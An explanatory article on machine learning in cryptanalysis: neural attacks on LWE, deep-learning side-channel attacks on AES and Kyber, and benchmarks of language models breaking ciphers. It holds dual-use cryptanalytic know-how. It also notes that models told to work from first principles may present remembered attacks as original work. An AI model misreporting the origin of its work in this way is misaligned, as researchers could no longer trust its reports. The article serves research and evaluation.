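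SALSA recovered secrets with three ones in up to 128 dimensions. The 128-dimensional case took about 5 million samples and 46 hours on two graphics processors (GPUs). But there are only 341,376 ways to place three ones among 128 positions, and Alfarano and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive search would have found every secret that SALSA did. The number of samples was also unrealistic, since an attacker gets only 768 from the smallest version of Kyber, the scheme that the US standardised in 2024 as ML-KEM.

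Sparse secrets, which consist mostly of zeros, are easier to recover because b then depends on only a few coordinates of a. A sum of three numbers below q wraps around the modulus q at most twice, while a sum of several hundred wraps many times. Wenger and colleagues tested this explanation in 50 dimensions by keeping every coordinate of a well below q, so that the sums wrapped less often. They could then recover secrets with 15 ones instead of four.

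### Shrinking the numbers first

An attacker can't choose samples with small coordinates, but she can make them by combining the samples she intercepts. Adding or subtracting two LWE samples gives another valid sample with the same secret and a larger error. Lattice reduction, the standard tool of conventional attacks, searches for combinations in which many of the coordinates are small. In 2023, Li, Sotakova and colleagues added this step to SALSA to create PICANTE, which needs only four intercepted samples per dimension and recombines them into about 4 million training pairs.

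*SALSA VERDE* (2023) improved the preprocessing and extended the attack to ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. *Salsa Fresca* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) made the preprocessing 25 times faster and encoded each number as a point on a circle, which puts q − 1 next to 0. Later that year, many of the same researchers extended the attack to more kinds of secret in *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024). The table gives a leading result for each step. The success rates for VERDE and the 2026 attack are estimates by Alfarano and colleagues.

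| Attack | Dimension | Size of q | Non-zero entries | Intercepted samples | Computing time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA, 2022 | 128 | 8 bits | 3, binary | 5 million | 46 hours on two GPUs | not given |
| PICANTE, 2023 | 350 | 32 bits | 60, binary | 1,400 | not given | not given |
| VERDE, 2023 | 512 | 41 bits | 63, binary | 2,048 | not given | 15% |
| Benchmark version, 2024 | 1,024 | 50 bits | 17, ternary | 4,096 | 31,000 CPU-hours, 5,400 GPU-hours | 1 of 10 |
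| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 41 bits | 75, binary | 2,048 | 5 days on one GPU per network, plus preprocessing | 63% |

The size of the modulus q matters as much as the dimension. For a fixed dimension, LWE becomes easy once q is large enough, because the errors are tiny by comparison. A 41-bit modulus is around 2 trillion, while Kyber's 12-bit modulus is 3,329. With a 12-bit modulus, the 2026 attack recovers at most 14 ones, and only in 256 dimensions.

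Alfarano and colleagues made their gains mostly by training on more data and showing the network each example several times. They estimate that the share of secrets they can recover rose from 15% to 91% for secrets with 63 ones in the 512-dimensional setting. Larger networks didn't help. The researchers set the table's record of 75 ones with synthetic training data that imitate the output of lattice reduction. With samples they had actually preprocessed, they reached 70. They found little difference between the two kinds of data elsewhere, so the record is plausible, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack from intercepted samples to secret.

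Real preprocessing is expensive. Producing 400 million samples in 256 dimensions took about 40 million CPU-hours, or some 4,600 years on a single processor.

### What the network contributes

Lattice reduction leaves a block of coordinates at the beginning almost untouched and makes the rest small. The researchers call the secret's entries in that block "cruel" and the others "cool". Once the attacker knows the cruel entries, she can subtract their contribution and find the cool ones by a form of linear regression, without a network. In the 2026 attack, the network mainly ranks the cruel entries by how likely they are to be non-zero. A program turns the ranking into 15,000 guesses, and regression then finds the cool entries.

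The number of cruel ones is therefore a better measure of the network's contribution than the total number of ones. Wenger and colleagues found in their benchmark that the networks never recovered a secret with more than three non-zero cruel entries. SALSA had recovered secrets with three ones in its largest cases, without preprocessing. Between 2022 and 2024, the total rose from three to more than 60, while the part the network had to find hardly changed. Nearly all of that progress came from lattice reduction and choosing moduli for which it works well.

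The 2026 attack raised the number of cruel ones the network could recover from three to eight. Without preprocessing, in 64 dimensions, the networks recovered secrets with six ones. These are advances in learning modular arithmetic, but they are still small as cryptanalysis. In the setting with 256 dimensions and a 20-bit modulus, where Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with 70 ones, only 34 entries are cruel. There are about 25 million ways to place up to eight ones among 34 positions. Testing each would take many samples, because preprocessing makes the errors large, but 25 million candidates is a very small search in cryptanalysis.

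An attack can also recover a secret with many ones and still have a low success rate, since that secret may happen to have few ones in the cruel block. Alfarano and colleagues point this out and calculate expected success rates for their two easier settings. The same calculation gives a lower rate for the 12-bit modulus, where they recovered a secret with 14 ones. In that setting, 143 of the 256 entries are cruel, and only about one secret in ten with 14 ones has five or fewer of them in the cruel block, which was the most the networks could recover.

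### Conventional attacks on the same problems

Lattice cryptographers objected early. At the Crypto conference in August 2023, Ducas, Postlethwaite and Sotáková (2023), in *Salsa Verde versus the Actual State of the Art*, compared VERDE with conventional attacks on two of VERDE's own test problems. VERDE had used about 270 times as much processor time as the conventional attack on one problem and 990 times as much on the other. The scripts for the conventional attacks came to fewer than 100 lines of code. Sotáková had also worked on PICANTE.

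The Meta group's 2024 benchmark compared four attacks on the same secrets. Some of the test problems had Kyber's dimension and modulus, but with secrets far sparser than Kyber's. One of the attacks, Cool and Cruel, came from an overlapping team. It uses the same preprocessing but replaces the network with a search through the possible cruel entries. In all six settings, it recovered denser secrets than the network did, using a twentieth as many preprocessed samples. The primal attack, a standard lattice attack, recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours. The researchers concluded that Cool and Cruel was the best attack on their benchmark. They also noticed that a poor random number generator for the vectors a let them recover much denser secrets, so a flaw in the experimental code could easily be mistaken for progress in this field.

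Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2026), in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE*, disputed the comparison with the primal attack. The benchmark had run that attack on the whole secret at once. When a secret is mostly zeros, cryptanalysts usually guess where some of the zeros are, drop those coordinates and solve the smaller problem. If a secret has eight non-zero entries among 384 and the attacker drops 189 coordinates at random, about one attempt in 243 drops only zeros. Karenin and colleagues solved seven out of ten such problems this way, in about two hours each on a single server.

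They also ran a related attack, Guess and Verify, on the Meta group's own problems. These are the results for Kyber's dimension of 512 and its modulus of 3,329, with the first two rows from the Meta benchmark:

| Attack | Non-zero entries | Secrets recovered | CPU core-hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 1 of 10 | 90,000 | 2,048 |
| Cool and Cruel | 11 | 2 of 10 | 4,508 | 26 |
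| Guess and Verify | 11 | 5 of 6 | at most 523 | 6 |
| Guess and Verify | 12 | 4 of 5 | at most 2,773 | 30 |

Karenin and colleagues had a newer type of GPU and faster lattice-reduction software, so the ratios overstate the advantage of the method itself. When they ran Cool and Cruel and the primal attack on the same machine, the results were closer. The primal attack did better on most of the 128-dimensional problems, but Cool and Cruel solved one 192-dimensional set in all ten attempts, while the primal attack solved it in five. The gap in the table between the primal attack and the transformer is still far too wide for hardware to explain. Kirshanova adds in a talk on the same work that the primal attack needs fewer LWE samples than Cool and Cruel, which would matter to a real eavesdropper.

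The same paper shows that Cool and Cruel is a version of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017. Such an attack uses short vectors to tell LWE samples from random numbers, which lets it recognise a correct guess of part of the secret. SALSA's successors train on the same reduced data, and the network appears to Karenin and colleagues to run a "black box dual attack". They didn't examine what the networks compute, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the evidence on cruel entries well and resembles what Benamira and colleagues found for Gohr's network on Speck.

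Nobody has yet run the improved 2026 networks against Guess and Verify. Alfarano and colleagues write that their attack outperforms conventional ones at comparable budgets, but the conventional attack they compared it with is Cool and Cruel. In 512 dimensions with a 28-bit modulus, their networks recovered 12 ones, while Guess and Verify recovered 25 non-zero entries in all five attempts. The comparison is rough, because the problems Guess and Verify solved had smaller errors and the extra algebraic structure that Kyber uses. Still, it gives little reason to think the networks now match Guess and Verify.

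### The distance to ML-KEM

The smallest version of ML-KEM has a secret of 512 entries between −3 and 3. Each entry is zero with probability 20/64, so a typical secret has about 352 non-zero entries. The best published neural network attack at this dimension and modulus recovered a secret with nine non-zero entries, in one attempt out of ten. The best conventional attack in the table recovered one with 12. These attacks would not break even a small minority of real keys, because the chance that an ML-KEM key of this size has 12 or fewer non-zero entries is less than one in 10^230.

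Preprocessing offers little help at these parameters. In the benchmark, lattice reduction left 388 of the 512 coordinates untouched, compared with 46 in the 41-bit setting where the networks do best. A typical ML-KEM secret would have about 267 non-zero entries among those 388, and no network has succeeded with more than eight. Secrets in the larger versions of ML-KEM have 768 and 1,024 entries. Li and colleagues said PICANTE did not threaten the proposed standards, and the later papers do not change that conclusion.

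Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, sometimes uses sparse secrets because they reduce the computation needed. The HEAAN scheme uses 64 non-zero entries among 32,768, and according to Karenin and colleagues, researchers have proposed secrets with only 22 or 24 in large dimensions. Those numbers are within the range that networks have handled, but the dimensions are far larger than the 1,024 of the biggest solved problems. Karenin and colleagues judge that existing schemes are safe from attacks in this sparse regime, though the regime is close to the settings that designers of fast homomorphic encryption would like to use.

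## Machine learning on power and electromagnetic measurements

Neural networks that attack Speck or LWE use only data that an eavesdropper could intercept. An attacker close to the encrypting device can also measure its power draw or pick up its electromagnetic field with a small coil. Researchers have used such measurements to recover keys from AES with all its rounds, with deep neural networks since 2016 and simpler networks before that.

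Spies exploited these leaks long before anyone applied machine learning to them. Picek (2025) recounts in a lecture, *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, that in 1965 MI5 put a microphone near the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine and worked out its rotor positions from the sound. The first academic paper on timing leaks appeared in 1996, and the first on power leaks in 1999.

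### How a chip gives away its key

A chip's transistors draw power when they switch between 0 and 1, so the power needed to overwrite a byte depends on how many of its bits change. The effect is small and mixed with the power drawn by the chip's other activity, but it recurs every time the chip handles the same value.

In its first round, AES combines each byte of the plaintext with a byte of the key and looks up the result in a fixed table. An attacker who knows the plaintext can work out what the table would return for each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, and see which prediction best fits the measurements. She repeats this for each of the 16 key bytes, so she compares 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates instead of 2^128. The later rounds, which defeat conventional cryptanalysis, don't protect the key because she uses measurements from the first round.

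In a direct attack, the attacker has measurements only from the target and may need millions of them, according to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025). A profiling attack needs far fewer measurements from the target, sometimes only one, but it requires a copy of the device. The attacker runs the copy with keys she knows, records many traces and labels each with the value the chip was handling. She uses these to build a model of the traces each value produces, then applies the model to traces from the target. The classic version, the template attack of 2002, assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, whereas a neural network can learn the shape of the noise from the traces.

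Published trace counts usually cover only the attack on the target. A "single-trace" attack may follow training on 50,000 traces from a copy of the target. Picek, Perin and colleagues found 183 papers on the subject for their 2023 review, *Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis*, and note that researchers normally let the attacker collect as many training traces as she likes. The attacker also needs physical access to the target for long enough to measure it.

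### Measuring success

For each trace, the network gives a probability to each of the 256 values that the table might have returned. Each candidate key byte k predicts one of those values. If p_i(k) is the probability that the network gives to that value for trace i, the score of k after n traces is

S(k) = log p_1(k) + log p_2(k) + … + log p_n(k).

The attacker sorts the candidates by score. The position of the correct one is the key rank, which some papers count from 0 and others from 1. Researchers repeat the attack on different sets of traces, average the rank, and usually report how many traces it takes for the average to reach the top. If the traces contained no information, the average would be about 128.

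A network with 0.4% accuracy on single traces, barely better than random guessing, can still reveal the key because small advantages add up over many traces, as they do over many ciphertext pairs. Picek and colleagues recommend training the same network design several times and reporting all the results, because they vary between runs.

Many papers attack only one key byte and treat success as proof that the implementation is weak. An attack can also recover the whole key without ranking the correct value of every byte first. If the correct value were among the top ten candidates for each of the 16 bytes, at most 10^16 keys, or about 2^53, would be left to try. At Gohr's rate of 2^28 keys a second, that would take 14 months on one processor core, or about two days on 200.

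### Results on bare and masked chips

Maghrebi, Portigliatti and Prouff published the first deep-learning attacks of this kind in 2016. They compared several types of network on AES running on an FPGA (a programmable chip) and on an 8-bit microcontroller. The survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) summarises their results, which make up the first four rows of the table. The other rows come from *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks* (2020).

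| Year | AES implementation | Protection | Network | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FPGA | None | Convolutional | 200 |
| 2016 | Microcontroller | None | Autoencoder | 20, for four key bytes |
| 2016 | Microcontroller | Masking | Autoencoder | 500 |
| 2016 | Microcontroller | Masking | Convolutional | 1,000 |
| 2020 | Not given | None | Convolutional | 300 |
| 2020 | Not given | None | Multilayer perceptron | 340 |
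| 2020 | Not given | Random noise | Convolutional | 2,650 |
| 2020 | Not given | Random noise | Multilayer perceptron | More than 10,000 |
| 2020 | Not given | Designed to mislead networks | Both | More than 10,000 |

Masking, the protection used in the 2016 experiments, splits every sensitive value into random-looking shares. In the simplest version, the chip draws a random byte r for each encryption and handles r and s ⊕ r instead of the secret value s. (⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 wherever the bits of two bytes differ.) Neither share reveals anything about s on its own, so the attacker has to combine information about both.

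A simplified calculation shows what this costs her. Suppose that one trace lets her guess a bit of either share correctly 55% of the time. Her guess for the secret bit is right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505.

Masking has cut the attacker's lead over random guessing from 5 percentage points to 0.5. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of traces, so she now needs about 100 times as many. Adding a third share to the masking would multiply that number by 100 again.

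But if the chip has so little noise that she guesses each share correctly 95% of the time, she still gets the secret bit right 90.5% of the time, and masking hardly slows her down. Masking therefore works well only when the chip is also noisy. Picek and colleagues describe the chips in the early deep-learning papers as low-noise, which helps explain why recovering a masked key took only 500 traces.

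The attacker doesn't need to know the random masks to train the network. Picek and colleagues report that networks trained on labels that ignore the masks still locate both shares in the trace and combine them.

### Jitter and the ASCAD dataset

Other countermeasures hide the signal by adding noise or by shifting operations in time with random delays or an unsteady clock. When the timing shifts, conventional attacks have to line up the traces before comparing them. In 2017, Cagli, Dumas and Prouff showed that convolutional networks can often skip this step, because they apply the same small filters all along the trace and can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. The researchers also made extra training traces by distorting the timing of real ones, which improved the attack considerably.

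Such results were hard to compare because researchers used different chips and often kept their network designs secret. Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues (2019) therefore published traces and code for a common test in *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database*. They wrote a masked version of AES for an 8-bit microcontroller and recorded the chip's electromagnetic field as it ran. The resulting database, ASCAD, contains 60,000 traces, 50,000 of them for training. Each trace originally had 100,000 measurement points, but the standard version keeps only the 700 around the handling of one masked byte.

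With well-aligned traces, the team's best convolutional network did about as well as a template attack. The team then shifted each trace by a random amount of up to 100 points. The template attack failed, while an early version of the network ranked the correct key byte about 40th on average after 5,000 traces. Widening the network's filters from 3 points to 11 improved the average rank to below 10.

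The choice of network made a large difference. VGG-16, an image-recognition network, worked well on ASCAD, but ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, also successful image networks, learned nothing useful. A network that other researchers had designed for side-channel attacks stayed at an average rank of about 128, no better than chance. So when an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether the device is secure or the network was badly chosen. If the researchers had tested only the multilayer perceptron, a simpler network, the noise-protected chip in the table would have looked safe for at least 10,000 traces.

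Later attacks on ASCAD were much more efficient. Picek and colleagues cite one that recovers the key from a single trace with a network of at most two hidden layers. Maghrebi (2019) found that deep learning remained very efficient against several countermeasures at once, in simulations and on traces from a test board.

A second version of the dataset, ASCADv2, was harder to attack. It has 810,000 traces from a newer chip that uses two kinds of mask and shuffles the order of its operations. When Picek and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had reported a successful attack on it without knowing at least one of the masks. They also wrote that no publication had shown how to bypass masking with many shares. However, they list a successful attack by Gohr and others on software for a small cipher, Clyde-128, in a competition that used three to eight shares.

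### Public-key schemes and ML-KEM

An attacker who targets a public-key scheme often gets only one trace, because many devices randomise the key each time or use it only once. But the classification task is easier, since the network often has to decide only whether each key bit is 0 or 1. Picek and colleagues describe an attack on a protected implementation of elliptic-curve signatures. A conventional method first guessed the key bits with 52% accuracy, and a network then corrected the errors step by step until the accuracy reached 100%.

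Most of these attacks need an expert to adapt them to each new device. In *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, Bursztein and colleagues (2023) tried to automate that work with GPAM, a single network design that they applied to both elliptic-curve signatures and AES. They found it competitive with the best attacks designed for a particular algorithm. It must still be retrained for each target, but adapting it takes only a few hours of computing on GPUs, which costs far less than hiring specialists. All the targets were research implementations, not commercial products.

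GPAM recovered only parts of the masked elliptic-curve keys, so a working attack required further processing of its output. Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026) used the same data to recover complete 256-bit key shares from single raw traces, some of which contain millions of measurement points. They first compressed the traces heavily, which reduced the computing power needed.

In *Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste* (2022), Dubrova, Ngo and colleagues also attacked protected software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. The software splits each secret into as many as six shares. They trained a neural network on an implementation with few shares, then copied part of that network into the one for the next larger number of shares. The final networks recovered individual bits of the encrypted message with over 99% accuracy. An attacker needs all 256 bits,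 because the message determines the key both sides will use. If each bit were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, a single attempt would recover the whole message about 8% of the time, though repeated measurements can raise that.

By the same arithmetic as before, 99% accuracy with six shares from a single measurement requires about 99.8% accuracy on each share. The chip must have leaked very clearly, and adding shares without adding noise gave it little protection. The attack didn't solve the lattice problem that Kyber's security depends on, although some news reports in 2023 presented the result as AI cracking a post-quantum standard.

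### Why unfamiliar hardware is harder

Most published attacks train and test on traces from the same physical device. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) notes, for example, that ASCAD's traces all come from a single microprocessor. A real attacker has to train on one chip and attack another. Even two chips of the same model differ slightly, and the probe position and the rest of the measuring equipment vary too. A network can learn the peculiarities of the training chip and then do much worse on the target, and tests on more traces from the training chip won't reveal this. Picek and colleagues describe a proposal to use at least three devices, one for training, one for choosing the network and one for the attack.

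Das and colleagues showed in 2019 that training on several devices can largely solve this problem for simple targets. They trained a network on several copies of a chip running AES, and it identified key bytes on other copies with over 99.9% accuracy. It needed at most ten traces and a few seconds. A conventional attack broke the same chips in a few minutes, so the network mainly saved time and traces.

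There is much less evidence about transfer between protected chips. According to Picek and colleagues, the only public AES dataset for studying transfer had no countermeasures and was easy to attack. Transfer to a different model from the same manufacturer, or to another manufacturer's chip, is even harder because the chip may run different instructions and draw power differently.

ASCAD makes the attacker's job easier in other ways. The team chose the 700 points using the masks, which a real attacker wouldn't normally know. In the original version, the training and attack traces share a key. Researchers have also spent years tuning networks on the same traces, so some of their choices may suit only this dataset.

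These advantages matter less to a laboratory that certifies chips. The laboratory wants to know how a device would hold up against the strongest plausible attacker, and it can often get the keys and design details from the manufacturer, so it is sensible to assume an unrealistically strong attacker. The same results are much weaker evidence of whether a thief could extract the key from a stolen device. Picek and colleagues write that academic targets are falling behind the better-protected ones that industry uses. They mention an attack on a commercial product, Google's Titan security key, but it used clustering, a simpler form of machine learning, and they consider the attack of little practical relevance.

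In a newer review, last revised in June 2026, Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025) report that current methods break several targets with a single trace, but that fully reproducing the results is difficult and takes a careful experimental setup.

### Language-model agents

Language models could take over some of the specialist's work, such as writing analysis scripts and choosing what to try next. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA as the first language-model agent for physical side channels. The model reads a description of the hardware, writes measurement scripts and revises them in response to statistical tests. The survey argues that such agents lower the cost of an attack and the expertise it requires. However, *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), which also proposes agents for finding leaks, states that nobody had studied the approach systematically.

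The savings from agents may be modest in attacks where automated tuning has already cut the adaptation to a few hours of GPU time. Agents could help more with tasks that still need judgement, such as choosing which part of a trace to examine or working out why an attack has failed. They would still need someone to obtain a similar device and place a probe next to the target.

Because these attacks need physical access, the networks don't help an attacker who has only intercepted ciphertexts. The attacks recover real keys from full-strength AES without breaking the cipher or revealing anything new about its mathematics. ASCAD's traces cover only the first of the cipher's ten rounds, so adding more rounds would not have protected the key. Chip makers and programmers can reduce the leak without changing AES by improving the masking, adding noise or limiting how often a device uses the same key.

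## Benchmarks that set language models to attack ciphers

Gohr had to train a new network for each version of Speck, whereas a language model can try any cipher described to it. Researchers first tested this by pasting encrypted text into a prompt. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted or encoded 501 texts in nine ways, from Morse code to AES, and asked seven models to recover the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of the texts exactly when the cipher shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. It recovered 1% with the Vigenère cipher, which varies the shift according to a keyword and which cryptanalysts have been able to break since the 19th century. It recovered none of the texts encrypted with AES or RSA.

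We can learn little from those last two results. The AES texts had a random 128-bit key, so the best cryptanalyst would also have scored zero. The RSA task was far too easy. RSA is secure only if nobody can factor the modulus, a number in the public key. Real moduli have hundreds of digits, but the test used 3233, which is 53 × 61. The sample ciphertext also has a separate number for each character, so anyone could encrypt the alphabet with the public key and match the results to the ciphertext. The models probably failed because they had to do the arithmetic in a short written answer, without running a program.

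Capture-the-flag contests are closer to real attacks. Competitors get the source code of a flawed system and exploit the flaw to find a hidden string, the flag. Cybench, a set of contest challenges for testing language models, has 16 on cryptography, according to *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). AICrypto's own benchmark has 150, along with 135 multiple-choice questions and 30 proofs from university courses. For each contest challenge, models could run programs, take up to 100 actions and make three attempts.

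Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 234.8 out of 300, while human experts scored 267. The top models beat the experts on the multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI's o3 got three of 135 wrong, and came close to them on the proofs. They did much worse on the contest challenges. Newer models have since caught up on at least the older contest sets. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 100% on InterCode-CTF, which includes 15 cryptography tasks.

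Contest designers deliberately put a weakness in each challenge. In one AICrypto challenge, the program encrypts the same message twice under the same RSA modulus with different exponents, a mistake that textbooks warn about. A competitor knows that there is a mistake and that other people can find it in a weekend. A cryptanalyst who studies a real scheme doesn't know whether it has any weakness, and its designers have already removed the ones they knew about. Contest scores therefore measure how well a model recognises and exploits familiar mistakes. This skill is useful for auditing software, but the scores are poor evidence that a model can find an unknown flaw in a serious design.

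### How CryptanalysisBench works

CryptanalysisBench, which Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026, has 191 tasks, each on a different scheme that cryptographers had seriously proposed. Of these schemes, 183 come from four competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): 15 block ciphers from the contest that produced AES, 50 hash functions, 63 post-quantum schemes and 55 lightweight schemes for authenticated encryption, which hides a message and adds a short tag that reveals tampering. The other eight include ChaCha, Speck and Present.

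The first tier contains 49 schemes with published practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes, nearly all without a known practical attack. Many of these left their competitions early and few people have studied them since, so they may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. The second tier also includes a "challenge set" of seven well-studied ciphers. As a long-term target for each, the researchers chose the highest number of rounds that anyone has attacked on paper, such as seven for AES.

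Each task uses two isolated environments. In one, the model has the scheme's source code, eight processor cores and the ability to run commands. The other runs the challenger, whose memory the model can't read. The model has two hours to study the scheme, choose one of the available games, such as forging a tag or recovering the key, and write a program that wins it. The benchmark then runs that program against fresh secrets, and the program has another two hours to finish.

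No expert has to judge whether an attack works, which removes a large source of error. But the method only counts attacks that finish in two hours on modest hardware, so a theoretical attack like the one on seven-round AES could never count, even if it were a major advance.

At full strength, most second-tier schemes resist such an attack, so the researchers also made easy, medium and hard versions with shorter keys, fewer rounds or other reduced parameters. For ciphers like AES, they used the reductions that cryptanalysts usually study. For most other schemes, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose parameters so that an attack would take about 2^30 to 2^40 operations on the easy version, 2^40 to 2^60 on the medium one and 2^60 to 2^80 on the hard one. Opus 4.8 was also one of the models they tested, but the results show no sign that proposing the parameters helped it.

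At Gohr's rate of 2^28 keys a second per core, eight cores can test about 2^44 keys in two hours. A model therefore can't solve a hard version by running an attack that takes the estimated amount of computation. It has to find an attack that takes less, unless the code has a bug or the reduction has accidentally weakened the scheme. For example, one reduced version of the hash function Twister never processed the last part of the message, so finding two files with the same fingerprint was trivial. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from mistakes like this, and the researchers counted them separately.

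### Scores for five models

Fluri and colleagues ran each model twice on every task and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded. The last column shows a later test in which Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model, had 16 hours per task instead of two.

| Schemes | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tier (known practical attacks) | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% | 95.9% |
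| Second tier, easy version | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| Second tier, medium version | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% | 30.7% |
| Second tier, hard version | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Second tier, full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 15.6% |

Models have improved quickly on the first tier. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, broke none of the 49 schemes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, while Mythos 5 broke 42. All five models in the table broke the same 24 schemes, mostly by finding a weakness visible in the source code. In several authenticated encryption schemes, for example, the tag doesn't depend on the message's length, so two messages can share a tag and an attacker can substitute one for the other.

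About 78% of each model's wins in this tier exploited the scheme's design. The rest relied on errors in the reference code, the sample program that designers submit with their proposal. Fluri and colleagues left these errors in place because correcting and rechecking so many programs would have been too much work.

In the second tier, the percentages make the weaker models look better than they were. GLM-5.2's 8.5% on the hard versions represents about 12 schemes, but it broke only about one of them by cryptanalysis. The other wins came from coding errors, gaps in specifications and faulty reductions. Mythos 5 won on about 24 hard versions, roughly eight of them by cryptanalysis. On the easy versions, it used cryptanalysis for 38 of its roughly 50 wins. Its lead over the other models is therefore larger than it appears in the table, and it was the only one that could regularly attack the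 hard versions.

In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Bruce Schneier (2026), whose textbook had predicted that neural networks would find little in ciphers, called the benchmark's results early but worth watching. Anthropic describes its new attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on seven-round AES as separate projects that took days of computation and cost about $100,000 each, although Schneier mistakenly writes that Anthropic found them by using this benchmark. The attacks are a better guide to what a model can do with a large budget, since the benchmark tests several models on the same small one.

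### Fourteen schemes broken at full strength

Together, the five models broke 14 second-tier schemes with all their rounds and original parameters. Only two, SpoC and KINDI, had a design flaw.

SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme that reached the second round of NIST's lightweight cryptography competition. It repeatedly scrambles an internal state that initially contains the key. The 128-bit version skips the first scrambling step if there is no message and no accompanying data. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack that uses this omission to recover the full key from two requests to the encrypting device. Earlier public attacks had covered only reduced versions of SpoC's scrambling function, or had needed a great deal of data against the smaller 64-bit version. The new attack exploits the way SpoC uses the scrambling function, so it works no matter how strong that function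 is.

The break of KINDI, a post-quantum scheme that two parties use to agree on a secret key, involved a mistaken proof. In most such schemes, the recipient decrypts the incoming message, encrypts the result again and checks that the two ciphertexts match, which catches tampering. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and justified the omission with a proof that only one ciphertext could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong because slightly altered ciphertexts can still produce the same key. An attacker who can send altered ciphertexts and see whether the recipient still gets the same key can gradually learn the secret.

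Aumasson, the cryptographer who argued that ciphers use too many rounds, expects more finds of this kind. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he predicts that language models will find errors in security proofs and in estimates of the resources that published attacks need, but he does not expect them to break ciphers like AES. KINDI fits the first prediction well. SpoC is a symmetric scheme, in which both parties share a key, but it is hardly a counterexample to the second prediction, because it had received much less scrutiny than AES and the models found a slip in an unusual case.

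Two other schemes, LIMA and DAGS, failed because of gaps in their specifications. DAGS needs three independent random-looking functions, but its specification allows a programmer to use the same hash function for all three without keeping them separate.

The other ten schemes had bugs in their reference code. The code for EMBLEM, a post-quantum scheme, returned a value it had never set, which filled part of the public key with zeros. Counting all 14 as broken ciphers would overstate the result by a factor of seven, although finding ten such bugs automatically is still useful.

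### Remembering an attack or finding one

The 49 schemes in the first tier all have published attacks, which the language models may have seen in training. Fluri and colleagues told the models not to look up the schemes or recall known attacks. They checked transcripts of the models' work and found no such searches, but they could not stop a model from recalling an attack.

Sometimes models clearly recalled a known attack. Three Claude models recognised FEAL-4, an old cipher that textbooks use to teach differential cryptanalysis, and named the standard attack almost at once. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never mentioned it. They rewrote the cipher as equations and gave them to a general-purpose solver, which found the key. Opus 4.8 recognised the post-quantum scheme RLCE-KEM and rebuilt a complicated published attack on it in about 100 minutes. No other model managed this in the two-hour test.

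In other cases, the transcript doesn't show whether the model recalled an attack or worked it out. Mythos 5 wrote that there were known attacks on one scheme, "But I must work from first principles". A model instructed to do this may present a remembered attack as its own work. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate their count of independent discoveries.

To reduce the uncertainty, they included a scheme whose attack was too new for the models to have learned. AIMer is a signature scheme that won South Korea's post-quantum competition. Biryukov, García Fernández and Udovenko published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, whereas the training data of every tested model with a known cutoff ended in January or earlier. In the benchmark's version of the task, a user has wrongly combined the same secret with many different public values. Each value gives the attacker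 more equations about the secret, so the task gets harder as the number of values falls. The researchers tested six models, adding Claude Opus 4.7 to the original five:

| Public values available | Running time of the published attack | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|---|
| About 256 | Under a minute | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Under a minute | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 |
| 25 | Not given | Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 |
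| 15 | About an hour | None |
| 11 | About 33 hours | None |

The models all used an approach based on linear equations. None rediscovered the more complex published method, which combines the equations into a single polynomial and solves it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 also found that combining the equations in pairs cancels part of the secret, which reduces the number of public values needed to about 24. This trick isn't in the published paper. The winning models wrote their own small solvers, while general mathematical software ran out of memory or time on the same equations.

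The AIMer test is good evidence that models can devise an attack on an unfamiliar scheme, but weaker evidence of the limits of their ability. With 11 public values, the published attack takes 33 hours, so a model would have needed a much faster one to stay within the benchmark's limits. The failures with 15 public values are more informative, because an hour-long attack could have succeeded there. Chance also affected the results, since Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 public values but failed with 256, even though it could have ignored the extra ones.

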